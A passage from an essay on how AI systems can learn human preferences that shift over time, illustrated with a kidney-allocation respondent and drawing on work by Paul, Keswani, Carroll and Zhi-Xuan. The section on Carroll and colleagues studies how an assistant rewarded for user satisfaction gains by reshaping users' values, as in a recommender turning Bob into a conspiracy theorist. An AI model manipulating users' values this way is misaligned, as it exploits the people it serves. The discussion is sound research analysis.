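Some information is also unavailable in advance. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what becoming a parent will be like for them until they do it, and that it may change their core values. According to Bykvist's 2015 review of the book, Paul concludes that such a choice can be rational only if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. If someone has never cared for an elderly parent, a system that tries to predict their fully informed view of dependents may be guessing at the view of a rather different person.

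Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, proposes a different test for choices about one's own life, based on how a person feels about a life while leading it rather than how they would have felt about a life they never led. This test could settle some career choices, but not the kidney case, because the respondent won't live either patient's life.

### No settled preference

The respondent may have no preference between A and B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some options seem incomparable, and say that a good assistant should then help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

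In principle, a system could distinguish a tie from incomparability by adding one month of waiting and asking again. The extra month should tip an exact tie to B, but it should make no difference if the respondent can't compare duties to families with fairness to those who have waited. With Monday's weights and Bradley-Terry errors, however, the month would raise the chance of choosing B from 50% to only 50.4%, and a standard statistical test would need about 113,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

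If the system gives no answer, someone still has to receive the kidney, so the choice falls to a doctor, a lottery or the existing rules. That may be an improvement, but the respondent then has no influence on the outcome, even if they have strong views about which methods would be unfair.

### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice among these options depends on why the answer changed. A system should follow a change that comes from reflection or new values and ignore one that comes from fatigue or inattention. They add that users will lose trust in a system that misses legitimate changes, since its reasoning will no longer match theirs.

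This is hard to apply even to their own data. In their five-session kidney study, the participants with the most stable answers came to rely on fewer features. The system should use these participants' earlier answers if they were tired and looking for shortcuts, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The participants who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. Their preferences may not have formed yet, in which case the system should keep asking. Or they may believe that every case deserves a complex judgement, in which case the system could follow their current views and point out the inconsistencies.

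Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that even repeated choices over several sessions often can't show which explanation is right for a particular person, which they call a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, but only at the end. They recommend that future studies collect people's reasons along with their choices.

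Even when a respondent explains why their answer changed, deciding which answer to follow still takes judgement. Suppose the respondent says on Friday, "I talked to my brother, and he convinced me." Whether that counts as reflection or pressure depends on what the brother said and on where one draws the line between persuasion and manipulation.

### When the system changes the respondent

The problem is worse if the system caused the change. It might have shown the respondent an article about waiting lists, or asked so many questions about waiting that they began to think it mattered more. The respondent's later approval does little to justify the change. Pettigrew discusses this problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge changes someone's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed.

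Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given moment make up a cognitive state, θ, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the system's actions. Those actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The system influences someone if their reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

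By this definition, even a neutral survey can influence people. The selection rules described earlier treat the respondent's values as fixed, so they give the system no incentive to change those values. An assistant trained to maximise its user's satisfaction over time does have that incentive, because some values are easier to satisfy than others.

In one example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With his original values, he scores each conspiracy recommendation at −100. After the first one changes him, he scores them at +100. If the system makes three such recommendations and counts Bob's score at the time of each, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The total is 300 if all three are judged by his final values, and −300 if they are judged by his original values. The mathematics doesn't determine which total to use. The same numbers could also describe a change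 that most people would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can go wrong.

| Objective | Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
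| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | The system may block legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the system | The system can't aim to improve on those values, and may still influence the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | Values at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
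| Myopic reward | Current values, looking only one step ahead | The system may still influence people, for example with clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

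An assistant that follows a person's initial values can still have a reason to change that person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial values will push him into a poet's life and keep him there even after that life has made him hate being a poet.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could reach. From those policies, it selects one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. Suppose that, if the system does nothing, the kidney goes to whoever has waited longest. Giving it to A would then be worse by Friday's values, so the system has to leave it with B, even if the respondent's view on Monday was the wiser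 one. If the default had favored patients with dependents, the kidney would have gone to A under the same rule.

The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show that failure is common. In them, the system already knows every set of values a person might have and how its actions would change those values, so the failures don't come from uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose values are changing even though they have no theory of the best way to do it.

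### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these puzzles arise from treating the satisfaction of preferences as the goal. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a preference is better treated as evidence of those values and reasons. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. They argue that RLHF already works this way in practice, since annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

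On this view, a kidney allocation system should follow agreed standards, and the respondent's answers help show what those standards should be. The conflicting answers from Monday and Friday then look more like two readings from an imperfect instrument, which makes averaging them easier to defend.

A defender of preferences could reply that a good model would already account for all this by using informed preferences and by letting one person's preferences depend on other people's and on social norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both as partial solutions, but object that neither can distinguish a healthy influence from an oppressive one without some further standard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument. It reviews attempts to correct preferences for bias, addiction and the like, and concludes that each has to take its idea of a good preference from outside the theory.

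Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider preference learning reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Kidney allocation is also a narrow task, but it involves the kind of moral dilemma for which they think a single score is unsuitable.

A committee might also change its agreed standard, putting dependents first in spring and waiting time first in autumn. But unlike the respondent, it can decide in advance when it will review the rule, what evidence would justify a change, and which version applies to a kidney that arrives in the meantime.
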